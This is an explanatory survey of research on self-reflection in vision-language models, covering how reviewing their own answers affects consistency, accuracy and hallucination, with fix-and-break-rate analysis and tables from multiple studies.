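# Self-reflection in vision-language models: its effect on answer consistency and hallucination

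## What self-reflection means for a model that reads images

A vision-language model (VLM), or multimodal large language model, takes images and text as input and writes text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and receipts, and solve geometry problems from a diagram. A common mistake VLMs make is hallucination, meaning output that the image does not support, such as a mention of an object that is not there. Self-reflection is one proposed remedy, in which the model reviews its earlier answer or reasoning and may revise it, either because a user asks for a check or because it has been trained to check its work. Researchers want to know whether this makes answers more consistent and more often correct, and whether it removes hallucinations. The effect of a review depends on the information available to the model at that point, which in turn depends on how a VLM produces an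 answer.

### From pixels to words

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book, divides a VLM into a visual encoder, a language model, and a component that connects the two. A typical encoder cuts the image into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers. It then adjusts each list using the others, so that each carries some information about its square's surroundings. The resulting lists are visual tokens. A token is a unit of input to a language model; in text, it is a word or a piece of a word.

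The connecting component converts the encoder's output into the format that the language model uses for words. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, an early VLM that does this with a single trainable matrix. Qwen3-VL, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, uses a small network that merges each two-by-two group of visual features into one token, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). *VTCBench* (2025) gives the number of visual tokens as height times width divided by 16 × 16 × 4, so an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 784 tokens, one for each block of 32 by 32 pixels. Qwen3-VL also feeds features from three levels of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model, which preserves more visual detail, but any detail the encoder loses still never reaches the language model.

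The visual tokens then join the text. In Qwen2.5-VL, the previous generation, they enter the language model's input "like the embedding of any other token", as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) puts it. The language model writes its answer one token at a time. With v for the visual tokens, q for the question and t₁ to tₙ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of a whole answer is a product:

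p(t₁, …, tₙ | v, q) = ∏ᵢ p(tᵢ | v, q, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Every new word depends on the image, the question, and everything the model has already written, and the last of these matters most for self-reflection. The model combines them through attention. For each new token, it computes a weight for every earlier token and mixes their contents in proportion. The weights add up to one, so the image shares that total with a growing amount of text. Some newer designs reduce this computation. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes Qwen3.5 as using full attention in only one layer out of four, with an approximation in the other three.

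When a VLM without tools "looks again" at an image, its language model attends again to the same visual tokens, because the encoder does not process the image a second time. The image usually comes before the question, and each position in the sequence draws only on earlier positions, so those tokens contain no information about the question. The model therefore cannot get a closer view of the image, as a person might when checking a count.

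### Four things called self-reflection

At least four procedures are called self-reflection. The baseline for all of them is single-pass answering, in which the model answers only once.

In a second-turn review, the model answers, and the user then sends another message asking it to check that answer. *Self-Correction is More than Refinement* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tried four such messages. One, taken from text-only research, tells the model to "find problems with your answer". The other three direct it to the image and ask, for instance, whether it overlooked any details or misread the purpose of the scene. The model then writes a new answer based on the image, the question, its first answer and the request.

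A model makes an in-line check without being asked. Partway through its chain of thought, the reasoning text that precedes the final answer, it writes something like "wait, let me check the figure". *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) formalises this as one continuous output with no outside input: a response, a marker that opens the correction, and a revised response. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that in open-weight models, a user's instruction to re-examine the image, as in a second-turn review, had an effect that the model's own phrase did not.

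Trained reflection is reflection that a model learns in training. The Qwen Team released Qwen3-VL both as instruct models, which answer fairly directly, and as thinking models, which write a long chain of thought first. Its training after the initial phase included examples of long reasoning, imitation of stronger models, and reinforcement learning, a method that rewards outputs with good results. According to the work on rollout augmentation, reinforcement learning has few successful corrections to reward, because a model rarely produces an attempt that starts wrong and ends right. He and colleagues instead trained models on right and wrong answers from the models' own reviews, so that the first answer would be better and no review would be necessary.

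Assisted loops add something from outside, such as an object detector, a search engine or a second model that criticises the first. The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) separates this external feedback from feedback that a model gives itself. The distinction matters because a gain from an assisted loop may come entirely from the outside source. Intrinsic self-correction is reflection with no tool, second model, human hint or answer key. Experimenters can break these conditions by accident, for example by asking for a review only when the first answer was wrong, because the request itself then gives the model information from the answer key.

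### One question, answered three ways

He et al. report a case from InternLM-XComposer-2-7B, a small VLM. The model had to say how many chairs were in an image, choosing from four, three, two or five. It answered in a single pass, with no chance to revise. It reported two blue chairs and chose "two", which was wrong.

In the second-turn review, the user asked the model to check that it had considered all relevant aspects of the image and had not missed any details. The new reply counted two blue chairs and a white one and chose the right answer, "three". With an in-line check, the same correction would happen within one response. The reasoning would mention two blue chairs, include a phrase about checking the image again, add the white chair, and end with a final answer of three. It could just as well include that phrase and then repeat that there are two blue chairs, which would make the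 response seem more careful without improving it.

The model may have found the missing chair on its second look, as its reply names the chair's colour. But it could also have guessed. A question about missed details pushes a count upwards, and all three options other than "two" were higher, so a guess among them would have been right one time in three.

In another of their cases, the same review message led the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The image showed geometric objects, and the question asked for the shape of the other object with the same colour as a large shiny one. The model first answered "cylinder" correctly, although its stated reasoning compared shapes and ignored colour. After the review message, it listed two green cubes, a purple cylinder and the large shiny object, described the shiny object as a sphere (its first reply had called it a cylinder), and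 changed its answer to "sphere". The value of reflection therefore depends on both the fix rate, the fraction of wrong answers that become right, and the break rate, the fraction of right answers that become wrong.

### Why a check might help, and why it might not

The argument for self-reflection is that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, examined this hypothesis for text-only models and concluded that it holds for certain tasks whose answers are exceptionally easy to verify. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four given numbers to make 24. Finding a combination can take a long search, but checking one takes a line of arithmetic. A list of politicians born in New York is also easier to check than to write, because each name can be checked with a separate question. The same is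 somewhat true of image descriptions, because a caption that names ten objects can be turned into ten yes-or-no questions. A count of the chairs in an image is no easier to check than to produce, because checking it means counting again.

A second argument for self-reflection does not assume that the model is especially good at verification. In *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) treat a review as additional reasoning text. More reasoning may improve the answer, for the same reason that a chain of thought helps. If this is the only reason a review helps, a model that already reasons at length has less to gain from one.

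There is also evidence that models fail to correct errors they are able to correct. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own response, and tested 14 open-weight text models without special reasoning training. On average, the models' accuracy was 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in their own response than when it was in the user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's response reduced this gap by 89.3%. However, these errors were planted, and many were simple. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

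Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ask why a model that can correct its answer does not give the correct answer at once. They argue that a well-trained model with a good prompt already gives its best response on the first attempt, so asking it to review that response adds no information about the problem and may lead it to a worse one. Liu and colleagues reply that models sometimes answer wrongly despite having the relevant knowledge, so a second attempt could help.

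There is more reason to doubt self-reflection in a VLM than in a text model. A text model receives the whole question, whereas a VLM receives a compressed version of the picture, and the review uses the same network and the same visual tokens as the first answer. If the encoder lost a detail such as a white chair, no number of reviews will recover it. A review might catch the chair if the tokens contain it and the first answer missed it, but the review is not independent, because the first answer is part of its input and influences every word. How much reflection can help a VLM therefore depends heavily on which of these two failures is more common.

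### What text-only models had already shown

Most of these arguments were first made about models that read only text. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write a draft, criticise it, and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks, with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average. For several of the tasks with large gains, such as dialogue, the score was how often humans or GPT-4 preferred the output. In mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, the gain was at most 0.2 points, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of problems was that everything looked good.

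*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) described agents that attempt a task, receive a signal of success or failure, write down what went wrong, and try again with those notes. The system solved 91% of the HumanEval programming problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. Much of this relied on external feedback. The programming agent ran tests on its code, and on the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA the agent learned after each attempt whether its answer matched the answer key.

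Huang and colleagues then removed the answer key. With it, GPT-3.5 had improved from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Without it, every model they tested did worse after two rounds of review:

| Model | GSM8K (school mathematics): first answer → after two rounds | CommonSenseQA: first answer → after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.9% → 74.7% | 75.8% → 41.8% |
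| GPT-4 | 95.5% → 89.0% | 82.0% → 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% → 90.0% | 84.0% → 83.0% |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 62.0% → 36.5% | 64.0% → 36.5% |

The smallest drops mean little, since every model except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per test, so one percentage point is two questions. The drops for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 are too large to dismiss for this reason. Huang and colleagues also revisited a Self-Refine task in which the model must write a sentence that includes a long list of given concepts. Madaan and colleagues had reported that Self-Refine raised the score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement clearly in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered it to 75.1%.

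Liu and colleagues objected that a request to "find problems" implies that there are some. With a neutral prompt and no randomness in the model's output, GPT-3.5 improved on CommonSenseQA from 75.92% to 76.49%, or about seven questions in 1,221, in the best setup that began with a chain of thought. The wording evidently matters, though more for avoiding a loss of accuracy than for producing gains. In a 2024 review, Kamoi and colleagues found no major work that showed successful correction from a model's own prompted feedback on general tasks under fair conditions.

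Later results are more favourable. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares 11 correction methods on text tasks. Averaged over models, Self-Refine added 5.3 points on GSM8K and 22.1 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, while Reflexion without its tools lost 18.8 points on GSM8K. Part of the GPQA gain may have come from repairing a weak first prompt, because the average score before correction was 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing if the questions kept their usual four options.

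In CorrectBench, reasoning models, the text-only counterpart of thinking models, mostly scored higher than instruction-following models before any correction was added. DeepSeek-R1 scored 41.2% on GPQA at that stage, ahead of every instruction-following model tested, although another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, did poorly on several tests. Extra rounds of correction took more time and brought only marginal gains for DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues also count as a reasoning model. They suggest that such models already check their work as they go. That is plausible, but the models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison cannot show how much of the higher initial score comes from reflection.

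## Consistency, correctness, and the count of answers fixed and broken

Answer consistency is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question again, and accuracy is how often its answer is right. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, and self-reflection can raise either measure without raising the other. The number of individual answers that changed cannot be determined from the change in accuracy alone.

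### Three kinds of consistency

Agreement between repeated samples measures the randomness in the model's own output. The experimenter submits the same image and question several times, and the answers can differ because a model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. If the model gives answer k with probability pₖ, two samples agree with probability

Σₖ pₖ²

If a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, two independent answers will match 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of the time. If the two percentages are swapped, accuracy falls to 40% but consistency remains 52%.

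Agreement across inputs measures whether the answer stays the same after a change that should not matter, such as a reworded question or a slightly rotated image. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) shifted, cropped, rescaled and rotated images from SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test, and wrote text over some of them. About 8% of the altered versions changed Qwen3-VL-2B's answer, but 37.6% of the images had at least one version that did. The second figure is much higher because each image had about 24 versions. A consistency score is therefore hard to interpret unless the number of attempts is also given.

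In the same experiment, the more stable models were not always more accurate. Of the eight models tested, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B had the lowest accuracy, 33.0%, but also changed its answer on the smallest share of images, 19.9%. Gemma-3-12B was more accurate than Gemma-3-4B (53.0% against 47.0%) but changed its answer on more images (67.1% against 47.1%).

Stability across rounds of review measures whether the model keeps its answer after being asked to check it. Here the input does change, because it now includes the first answer and the request. The user may also want the answer to change, since a model that is perfectly stable under review never corrects its mistakes.

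### How consistency can rise almost alone

Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models*, optimized directly for agreement between answers. They used MM-R3, a benchmark that tests VLMs on reworded questions, images redrawn in other styles, and objects hidden behind a mask. Their method has the model answer several variants of one question, groups similar answers, and takes the most frequent answer in the largest group as the target. It then makes a few small updates to the model's final layer so that every variant produces that answer. The method uses no answer key. It also isn't self-reflection, because the model never reviews its answers, but it shows how useful a gain in consistency is by itself.

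On reworded questions, two updates raised the consistency of LLaVA-NeXT, a 7-billion-parameter VLM, from 49.2% to 83.4%, but its accuracy only from 42.9% to 44.5%. On restyled images, a version of the method that chooses the number of updates raised Qwen2-VL-7B's consistency from 61.7% to 99.1%, but its accuracy only from 21.1% to 22.6%.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring. Chou and colleagues count two answers as consistent if a language model rates their similarity in meaning above 0.7, but they count an answer as accurate only if its text closely matches the reference, so a correct answer in different words can be marked wrong. They also report average similarity in meaning for both comparisons, which is fairer and shows a smaller but still large gap. For LLaVA-NeXT on reworded questions, similarity between the model's own answers rose from 65.7 to 88.5, while similarity to the reference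 answer rose only from 64.9 to 68.7.

In one of their failures, the image was a dental office in four styles, and the model answered "barber shop", "room", "bathroom" and "barber shop". The method used the most common answer as the target, so it pushed the model towards agreeing on a mistake. It also tuned the model somewhat to the test itself. When Chou and colleagues made the updates with one set of rewordings and tested on another, the version with a variable number of updates raised LLaVA-NeXT's consistency to only 73.5%, and accuracy slipped to 42.7%.

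Accuracy can also rise much more than consistency. An earlier version of LLaVA, fine-tuned on MM-R3's training data, went from 16.1% to 63.9% accuracy at naming hidden objects, while its consistency went from 65.6% to 75.0%. Accuracy guarantees consistency only when a model is always right.

### Four outcomes of a review

After a review, each answer falls into one of four groups. Let a be the accuracy before the review, f the fix rate and b the break rate. As fractions of all questions, the groups are:

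| | Right after review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| **Right at first** | kept: a(1 − b) | broken: ab |
| **Wrong at first** | fixed: (1 − a)f | still wrong: (1 − a)(1 − f) |

The accuracy after the review is the sum of the left-hand column:

a′ = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) split self-correction into keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones. Later papers use the same calculation under other names.

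Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 70% accuracy, then reviews its answers with a break rate of 10% and a fix rate of 20%. It breaks 70 of its 700 right answers (7% of all questions) and fixes 60 of its 300 wrong ones (6%), so accuracy falls to 69%. A reader who sees only the two accuracy figures would conclude that the review did almost nothing, although 13% of the answers changed between right and wrong.

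Even 13% is a minimum, because an answer can change and still be wrong. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials-science questions, five non-thinking models reviewed their own solutions. Of the answers that stayed wrong, 56.1% repeated the first answer and 28.1% were different wrong answers.

VLMs also change answers in both directions when they aren't asked to review them, and the net change in accuracy hides most of these changes. The counts from Wani and colleagues for Qwen3-VL-2B add up to 2,136 broken and 1,809 fixed answers in 73,353 trials. Accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points, while 5.4% of answers changed between right and wrong. These totals exclude images with text written over them, because that text could name the right option.

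The accuracies before and after a review are not enough to work out how many answers it fixed and how many it broke. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) reexamines an experiment in which Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to 200 school mathematics problems. After one round, the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. GPT-4 started with nine wrong answers, so it could have fixed anywhere from none to all of them, a fix rate of 0% to 100%, while breaking between 8 and 17 right ones.

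### Why accurate models have more to lose

A review leaves accuracy unchanged when the broken and fixed shares are equal:

ab = (1 − a)f

For accuracy to stay the same, the fix rate must therefore be a/(1 − a) times the break rate. In the example with 70% accuracy, this multiple is 2.3, so a break rate of 10% requires a fix rate of 23.3%, and 20% is not enough. Reitich points out that the multiple rises steeply, from 3 at an accuracy of 75% to 19 at 95%. At 95%, a model that breaks more than one right answer in 19 loses accuracy even if it fixes every mistake.

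Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted all four outcomes for open-weight text models. Four of the results, on school mathematics (GSM8K) and yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ), show how much the starting accuracy matters:

| Model and test | Accuracy at first | Fix rate | Break rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
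| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |

Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B fixed the same fraction of their errors. The 70B model broke a much smaller fraction of its right answers, but it had so many more of them that it lost accuracy, while the 8B model gained 25.5 points. Olmo fixed fewer of its errors than Llama-3.1-70B but had a better net result because it kept its right answers. A model with 80% accuracy and the fix and break rates of Llama-3.1-8B would lose about eight points from the review.

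*MatSciBench* shows the same effect within one test. Across the five models, review worsened 342 answers and improved 233. The loss was largest on easy questions (2.6%) and smallest on hard ones (1.1%). In 69.6% of the worsened answers, the main cause was that the model saw a problem that did not exist.

The errors of a strong model may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) argues that weaker models make many shallow mistakes, such as arithmetic errors, while stronger models make fewer but deeper ones, such as setting up the problem wrongly. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors in that study and 22% of DeepSeek's. But a strong model's errors are not always harder to fix, since the DeepSeek model in Zhang's results had a high starting accuracy and the highest fix rate of the four models.

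### What happens over several rounds

If the fix and break rates stay the same in every round, the formula can be applied again and again. In the worked example, accuracy goes from 70% to 69%, then to 68.3%, then to 67.8%. It approaches a long-run level at which each round fixes as many answers as it breaks:

a∞ = f / (f + b)

With f = 0.20 and b = 0.10, the long-run accuracy is 66.7%. The formula does not include starting accuracy, so a model that started at 60% with the same rates would rise to 62% after one round and end at the same 66.7%. A given review therefore helps models that start below its long-run accuracy and harms those that start above it.

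Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the whole path. After t rounds, accuracy is

aₜ = a∞ + (1 − b − f)ᵗ (a₀ − a∞)

In the example, the distance from the long-run level shrinks by 30% each round. Yang and colleagues compared such curves with text models' results over five rounds of review and found a close fit. They also supplied Llama3-8B's first answers, varying its starting accuracy from 0% to 100%, and its accuracy converged to the same level each time.

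Their derivation holds for a single question when the model sees only its latest answer. Applying it to a whole test also requires assuming that the rates stay constant. Yang and colleagues checked this assumption on Llama3-8B, but it can fail because some questions have settled answers and others do not. Suppose that in the worked example the model never changes its answer on 800 of the 1,000 questions and gets 600 of those right. On the other 200, it starts with 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, breaks 70% of the right ones and fixes 60% of the wrong ones. The first round again breaks 70 answers and fixes 60, so accuracy falls to 69%. But in the second round it rises to 69.3%, and the long-run level is 69.2% instead of 66.7%, so counts from one round are not enough to distinguish the two models.

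He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, tested the constant-rate model on longer conversations. They asked text models mathematics questions, then sent the same short challenge nine times. They used 80% of the questions to estimate how often right answers became wrong and wrong answers became right, and used these rates to predict accuracy on the remaining 20%. When the challenge was "Think again", predicted accuracy at the tenth turn was off by 0.38 percentage points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.76 for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

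The long-run levels are less certain. When challenged with "Are you sure?", Gemini 1.5 Flash started at 41.4% accuracy and fell no lower than 36.4% in ten turns, but its calculated long-run accuracy was 25.8%. It may have been drifting slowly towards that level, or its accuracy may have been about to stop changing, and ten turns are too few to tell. GPT-4.1-nano, when told "You are wrong", dropped to 19.1% at one point, below its calculated long-run level of 21.8%. With constant rates, this can happen only if the model changes its answers so readily that f + b exceeds one, which makes accuracy swing back and forth around the long-run level. Sampling noise could also explain the drop, and He, Ramachandran and colleagues computed no error bars.

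The rates can also change for other reasons. In a conversation, the model's input includes all its previous answers and the earlier challenges, so the ninth request to think again differs from the first. The easy errors may also run out. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, DeepSeek gained almost nothing after the first round, while GPT-3.5 and Claude kept correcting errors through the third. Rates measured on one set of questions may not apply to another. Reitich found that rates pooled over arithmetic problems of different complexity could give wrong predictions when the mix of problems changed.

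### What chance alone would produce

Some answers become right by luck. Suppose a model with 70% accuracy on four-option questions switches 10% of its answers at random, regardless of the image or question. Of all its answers, 7% go from right to wrong. Another 3% were already wrong, and a third of these land on the right option, so 1% are fixed and accuracy falls to 64%. In general, with random switching among k options, the fix rate (the share of wrong answers that become right) is 1/(k − 1) of the break rate (the share of right answers that become wrong). If the switching is repeated, accuracy approaches 1/k, the same as pure guessing.

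By this standard, the review in the worked example is much better than random. Its fix rate is twice its break rate, whereas random switching would make it a third of the break rate. The review carries information about which answers are wrong, but it still lowers accuracy. A review that carries no such information can raise accuracy if the model starts below chance. On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10% and gained roughly two points over repeated challenges. He, Ramachandran and colleagues suggest that random switching explains the gain. With four options, switching a tenth of the answers at random would raise accuracy from 10% to 12% in a single round.

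A model that samples its answers will also fix and break some of them when it answers again without reflecting. If it gets a question right with probability p, the chance that the first answer is wrong and the second right is p(1 − p), and the chance of the reverse is the same, so a re-run fixes and breaks equal numbers on average. With 800 questions that the model answers the same way every time and 200 that it gets right half the time, a re-run would fix 50 answers and break 50 on average. A report that reflection fixed 5% of answers is therefore not evidence of a benefit until the fixes expected from a re-run are subtracted. When He, Ramachandran and colleagues repeated questions without challenging the answers, as a control of this kind, the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash changed far less than it did when they challenged them.

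On a test of limited size, a small net change may be due to chance. The worked example has 130 changed answers and a net loss of 10. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the net result would have a standard error of about √130, or 11 answers, so chance could easily produce a loss of 10. Zhang's count for Phi-4-reasoning-plus on GSM8K, 27 fixed and 31 broken, is likewise no evidence of harm.

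### When the procedure decides the count

An experimenter who stops the review as soon as the answer is right makes it impossible to break anything. Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 rose from 191 to 195 right answers out of 200 when the answer key decided which answers to revise. As Reitich notes, this rule fixes the break rate at zero, so the gain must consist of exactly four fixed answers. With b = 0, the formula for repeated rounds becomes

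aₜ = 1 − (1 − f)ᵗ (1 − a₀)

which tends to 100% for any fix rate above zero. Random guessing is enough. Starting from 70% on four-option questions, a program that replaced every wrong answer with a random choice among the other three options would reach 96% in five rounds, provided that someone told it when to stop.

Less obvious rules can have a similar effect. Zhang found that OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers on GSM8K both before and after review, with none fixed and none broken. This stability was partly due to the software, which asked the model whether to keep or change each answer and kept the original in 432 cases where the model had given no clear decision. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a length limit cut off 650 of the 1,319 initial chains of thought and 546 of the revised ones, so some changes may be due to the cutoff. The wording of the request matters too. Zhang gave 11 models five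 review instructions for the same first answers on BoolQ. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral instruction lowered it least. More forceful requests to switch added more broken answers than fixed ones.

### Multiple choice and free answers

Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, had six text models review their answers for up to five rounds, in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats. The questions either asked whom a pronoun refers to or invited a common misconception. The researchers report that open-ended answers changed more often, with useful corrections in the first rounds and more correct answers turned wrong later. With multiple choice, models mostly kept correct answers but rarely corrected a wrong first choice.

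Their accuracy figures are less regular. On the misconception questions, Llama-3.1-8B's multiple-choice accuracy rose from 52.6% to 64.2% over five rounds, while its accuracy with free answers barely changed, from 69.5% to 68.4%. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 53.7% to 67.4% in one round, then fell to 55.8% two rounds later. All these figures are multiples of 1/95, which suggests that the test had only 95 questions, each worth about one percentage point.

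One of Llama's reviews shows that the same difficulty can look different in the two formats. The question was which church all Mexicans belong to, and the right answer is that there is none. In the free format, the model first named the Roman Catholic Church and in the next round said that not all Mexicans belong to it. In the multiple-choice format, it moved from one wrong option to another, kept that answer for three more rounds, and chose the right option in the fifth.

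The formats also need different scoring. Rahmani and colleagues matched option letters for multiple choice but used language models to judge the free answers. A judge that scores two phrasings of the same answer differently would record a change that never happened. The odds that a random change fixes a wrong answer also depend on the format. On a yes-or-no question, changing a wrong answer always makes it right. With four options, a random change from a wrong answer is right one time in three, and with a free answer almost never. A 30% fix rate would therefore be unimpressive on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image if the model also changed 30% of its right answers, but it would be strong evidence of real correction if the model had to name the object itself.

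## What happens when a model is asked to check its answer

He et al. tested self-review on three small open-weight VLMs, all now more than two years old: MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5, InternLM-XComposer-2-7B and LLaVA-V1.5-7B. The models answered multiple-choice questions from six tests, 765 from RealWorldQA and 500 from each of the others. In a second turn, they reviewed every answer, right or wrong, without outside help.

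Averaged over the six tests with equal weight, all four review messages, the general request to find problems and the three about the image, lowered the accuracy (%) of every model:

| Model | Single pass | Find problems | Missed details | Context | Whole scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM | 63.7 | 52.9 | 57.7 | 54.7 | 51.6 |
| InternLM | 63.4 | 50.2 | 56.9 | 52.6 | 52.1 |
| LLaVA | 53.1 | 39.9 | 42.1 | 28.1 | 38.5 |

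Accuracy rose in only two of the 72 combinations of model, message and test. MiniCPM gained 3 points on SEEDBench with the whole-scene message, and InternLM gained 0.6 points (three questions) on MMStar with the message about missed details.

On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the message about missed details led MiniCPM and InternLM to change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. MiniCPM ended with 12 fewer right answers and InternLM with 78 fewer. InternLM had 391 right answers at first, so it changed at least 78 of them, about one in five, to wrong ones.

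More reviews did not help. He and colleagues asked MiniCPM for three reviews in a row on four of the tests, using the message that had worked best on each. Its accuracy on RealWorldQA went from 61.7% to 48.5% after the first review, 39.2% after the second and 42.6% after the third. On SEEDBench it rose from 66.8% to 69.8%, then fell below where it started, to 63.8% and 64.0%. That first gain was the best of the 72 results, so luck probably contributed to it.

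Some of the fixes were guesses. In the example with the chairs, He and colleagues note that the corrected reply had the right number of chairs but the wrong colours, so its mention of a white chair is weak evidence that the model had found the missing one. LLaVA-V1.5-13B, a larger model used in their training experiments, correctly changed its count of the species in a food-chain diagram from seven to eight, but its new list had only seven entries, two of them unnamed. The same model also changed a correct answer about the colour of a howler monkey to a wrong one. It first chose "black", but after the message asked for missed details, it switched to dark brown on the grounds that the fur might look that colour in certain light.

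### How far the result carries

All four messages end by telling the model to improve its answer, which implies that the answer has a fault. The results therefore measure the combined effect of checking an answer and being pressed to change it. The study by He and colleagues did not include a neutral message, and Zhang found that the wording of the request changes the ratio of wrong answers corrected to right answers made wrong in text models.

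Some of LLaVA's scores are also too low to result from bad choices alone. After the message about context, its accuracy on MMT-Bench fell from 36% to 12%. On four-option questions, a model that replaced every first answer with a random pick from the other three options would still have scored 21%. Many replies probably named no option that the scoring program could read and were counted as wrong, in which case the LLaVA row makes the harm look larger than it was.

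Newer models of similar size have also lost accuracy after reflecting. In *Reflect-R1*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models answer questions about long videos and then reflect without tools. Across two benchmarks, accuracy fell in seven of eight cases. Qwen2.5-VL-7B dropped from 48.6% to 42.0% on LongVideoBench and from 61.0% to 54.0% on VideoMME. VL-Rethinker, which had been trained to reflect, lost slightly more, 7.2 and 7.5 points. Vision-R1 and Video-R1 moved by less than 1.5 points. Chen and colleagues were arguing for their own system, which searches the video for more frames before it decides. It gained 2.8 and 1.4 points, but the search gave it evidence that the other models did not have.

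Larger closed models lose much less accuracy. *MMRefine* (Paik, Kim and Im, 2025) measured accuracy before and after self-reflection on MathVista, a benchmark of math problems with images. GPT-4o went from 60.5% to 61.2%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 63.0% to 63.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 71.6% to 70.6%. The open-weight Llama-3.2-Vision-11B went from 48.4% to 47.3%. These are single runs, and the changes are small enough to be noise. On MATH-500, which has no images, the three closed models gained between 0.8 and 1.8 points, and Llama's score stayed the same.

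### Detecting an error and repairing it

To fix an answer, a model must first detect that it is wrong and then find a better one. If d is the fraction of wrong answers that the model flags, and r is the fraction of flagged wrong answers that it repairs, the fix rate is

f = d × r

When a model checks its work, it can change a right answer to a wrong one if it first mistakes the right answer for an error. An accuracy figure combines error detection and repair, so it doesn't show whether a model that fixes few of its wrong answers is failing to detect them or failing to repair them. Several studies separate the two by supplying either the detection or the repair from outside the model.

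Liao, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Can Feedback Enhance Semantic Grounding in Large Vision-Language Models?*, asked models to name the object in a marked region of an image. They used 100 crowded scenes from the ADE20k dataset, whose labels cover 150 categories, and compared three ways of continuing after the first answer. In plain review, the user told the model to "carefully review and refine your answer". In the yes-or-no check, the same model saw the region cropped or marked and judged whether the proposed label fitted. It then received its own verdict and answered again. With perfect feedback, the verdict came from the answer key. The table shows accuracy (%) after the last round, which was the third for plain review and for GPT-4V, and the fifth for the rest:

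| Model | First answer | Plain review | Yes-or-no check | Perfect feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 35.9 | 28.5 | 40.3 | 53.2 |
| ViP-LLaVA | 35.9 | 25.7 | 36.5 | 53.1 |
| CogVLM | 16.0 | 9.1 | 18.6 | 22.1 |
| GPT-4V | 40.4 | 23.0 | 42.4 | 53.3 |

Plain review hurt GPT-4V, the strongest of the four models, the most, so the losses in the study by He and colleagues are not limited to small models. On a second dataset, COCO, plain review improved only CogVLM, by 1.1 points, while the yes-or-no check improved all four models by 1.9 to 4.5 points.

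The yes-or-no check has two advantages over plain review. The model gives a verdict before changing anything, so an answer that passes stays as it is. The encoder also receives a new image, cropped to remove the rest of the scene. The check is not purely intrinsic, because something outside the model has to select the region to crop.

Even when feedback correctly identified every wrong answer, the models failed to fix most of their errors. After one round, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 35.9% to 45.4%. Assuming no right answers changed, LLaVA-1.5 corrected about 15% of its wrong answers and GPT-4V corrected 16%. Being told that an answer is wrong rules out only one of the 150 labels. When Liao and colleagues gave the open-weight models the correct label, LLaVA-1.5 scored 94.8%, CogVLM 77.0% and ViP-LLaVA 75.0%. Some of the remaining errors may come from the scoring, which matched each reply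 to the label with the most similar meaning.

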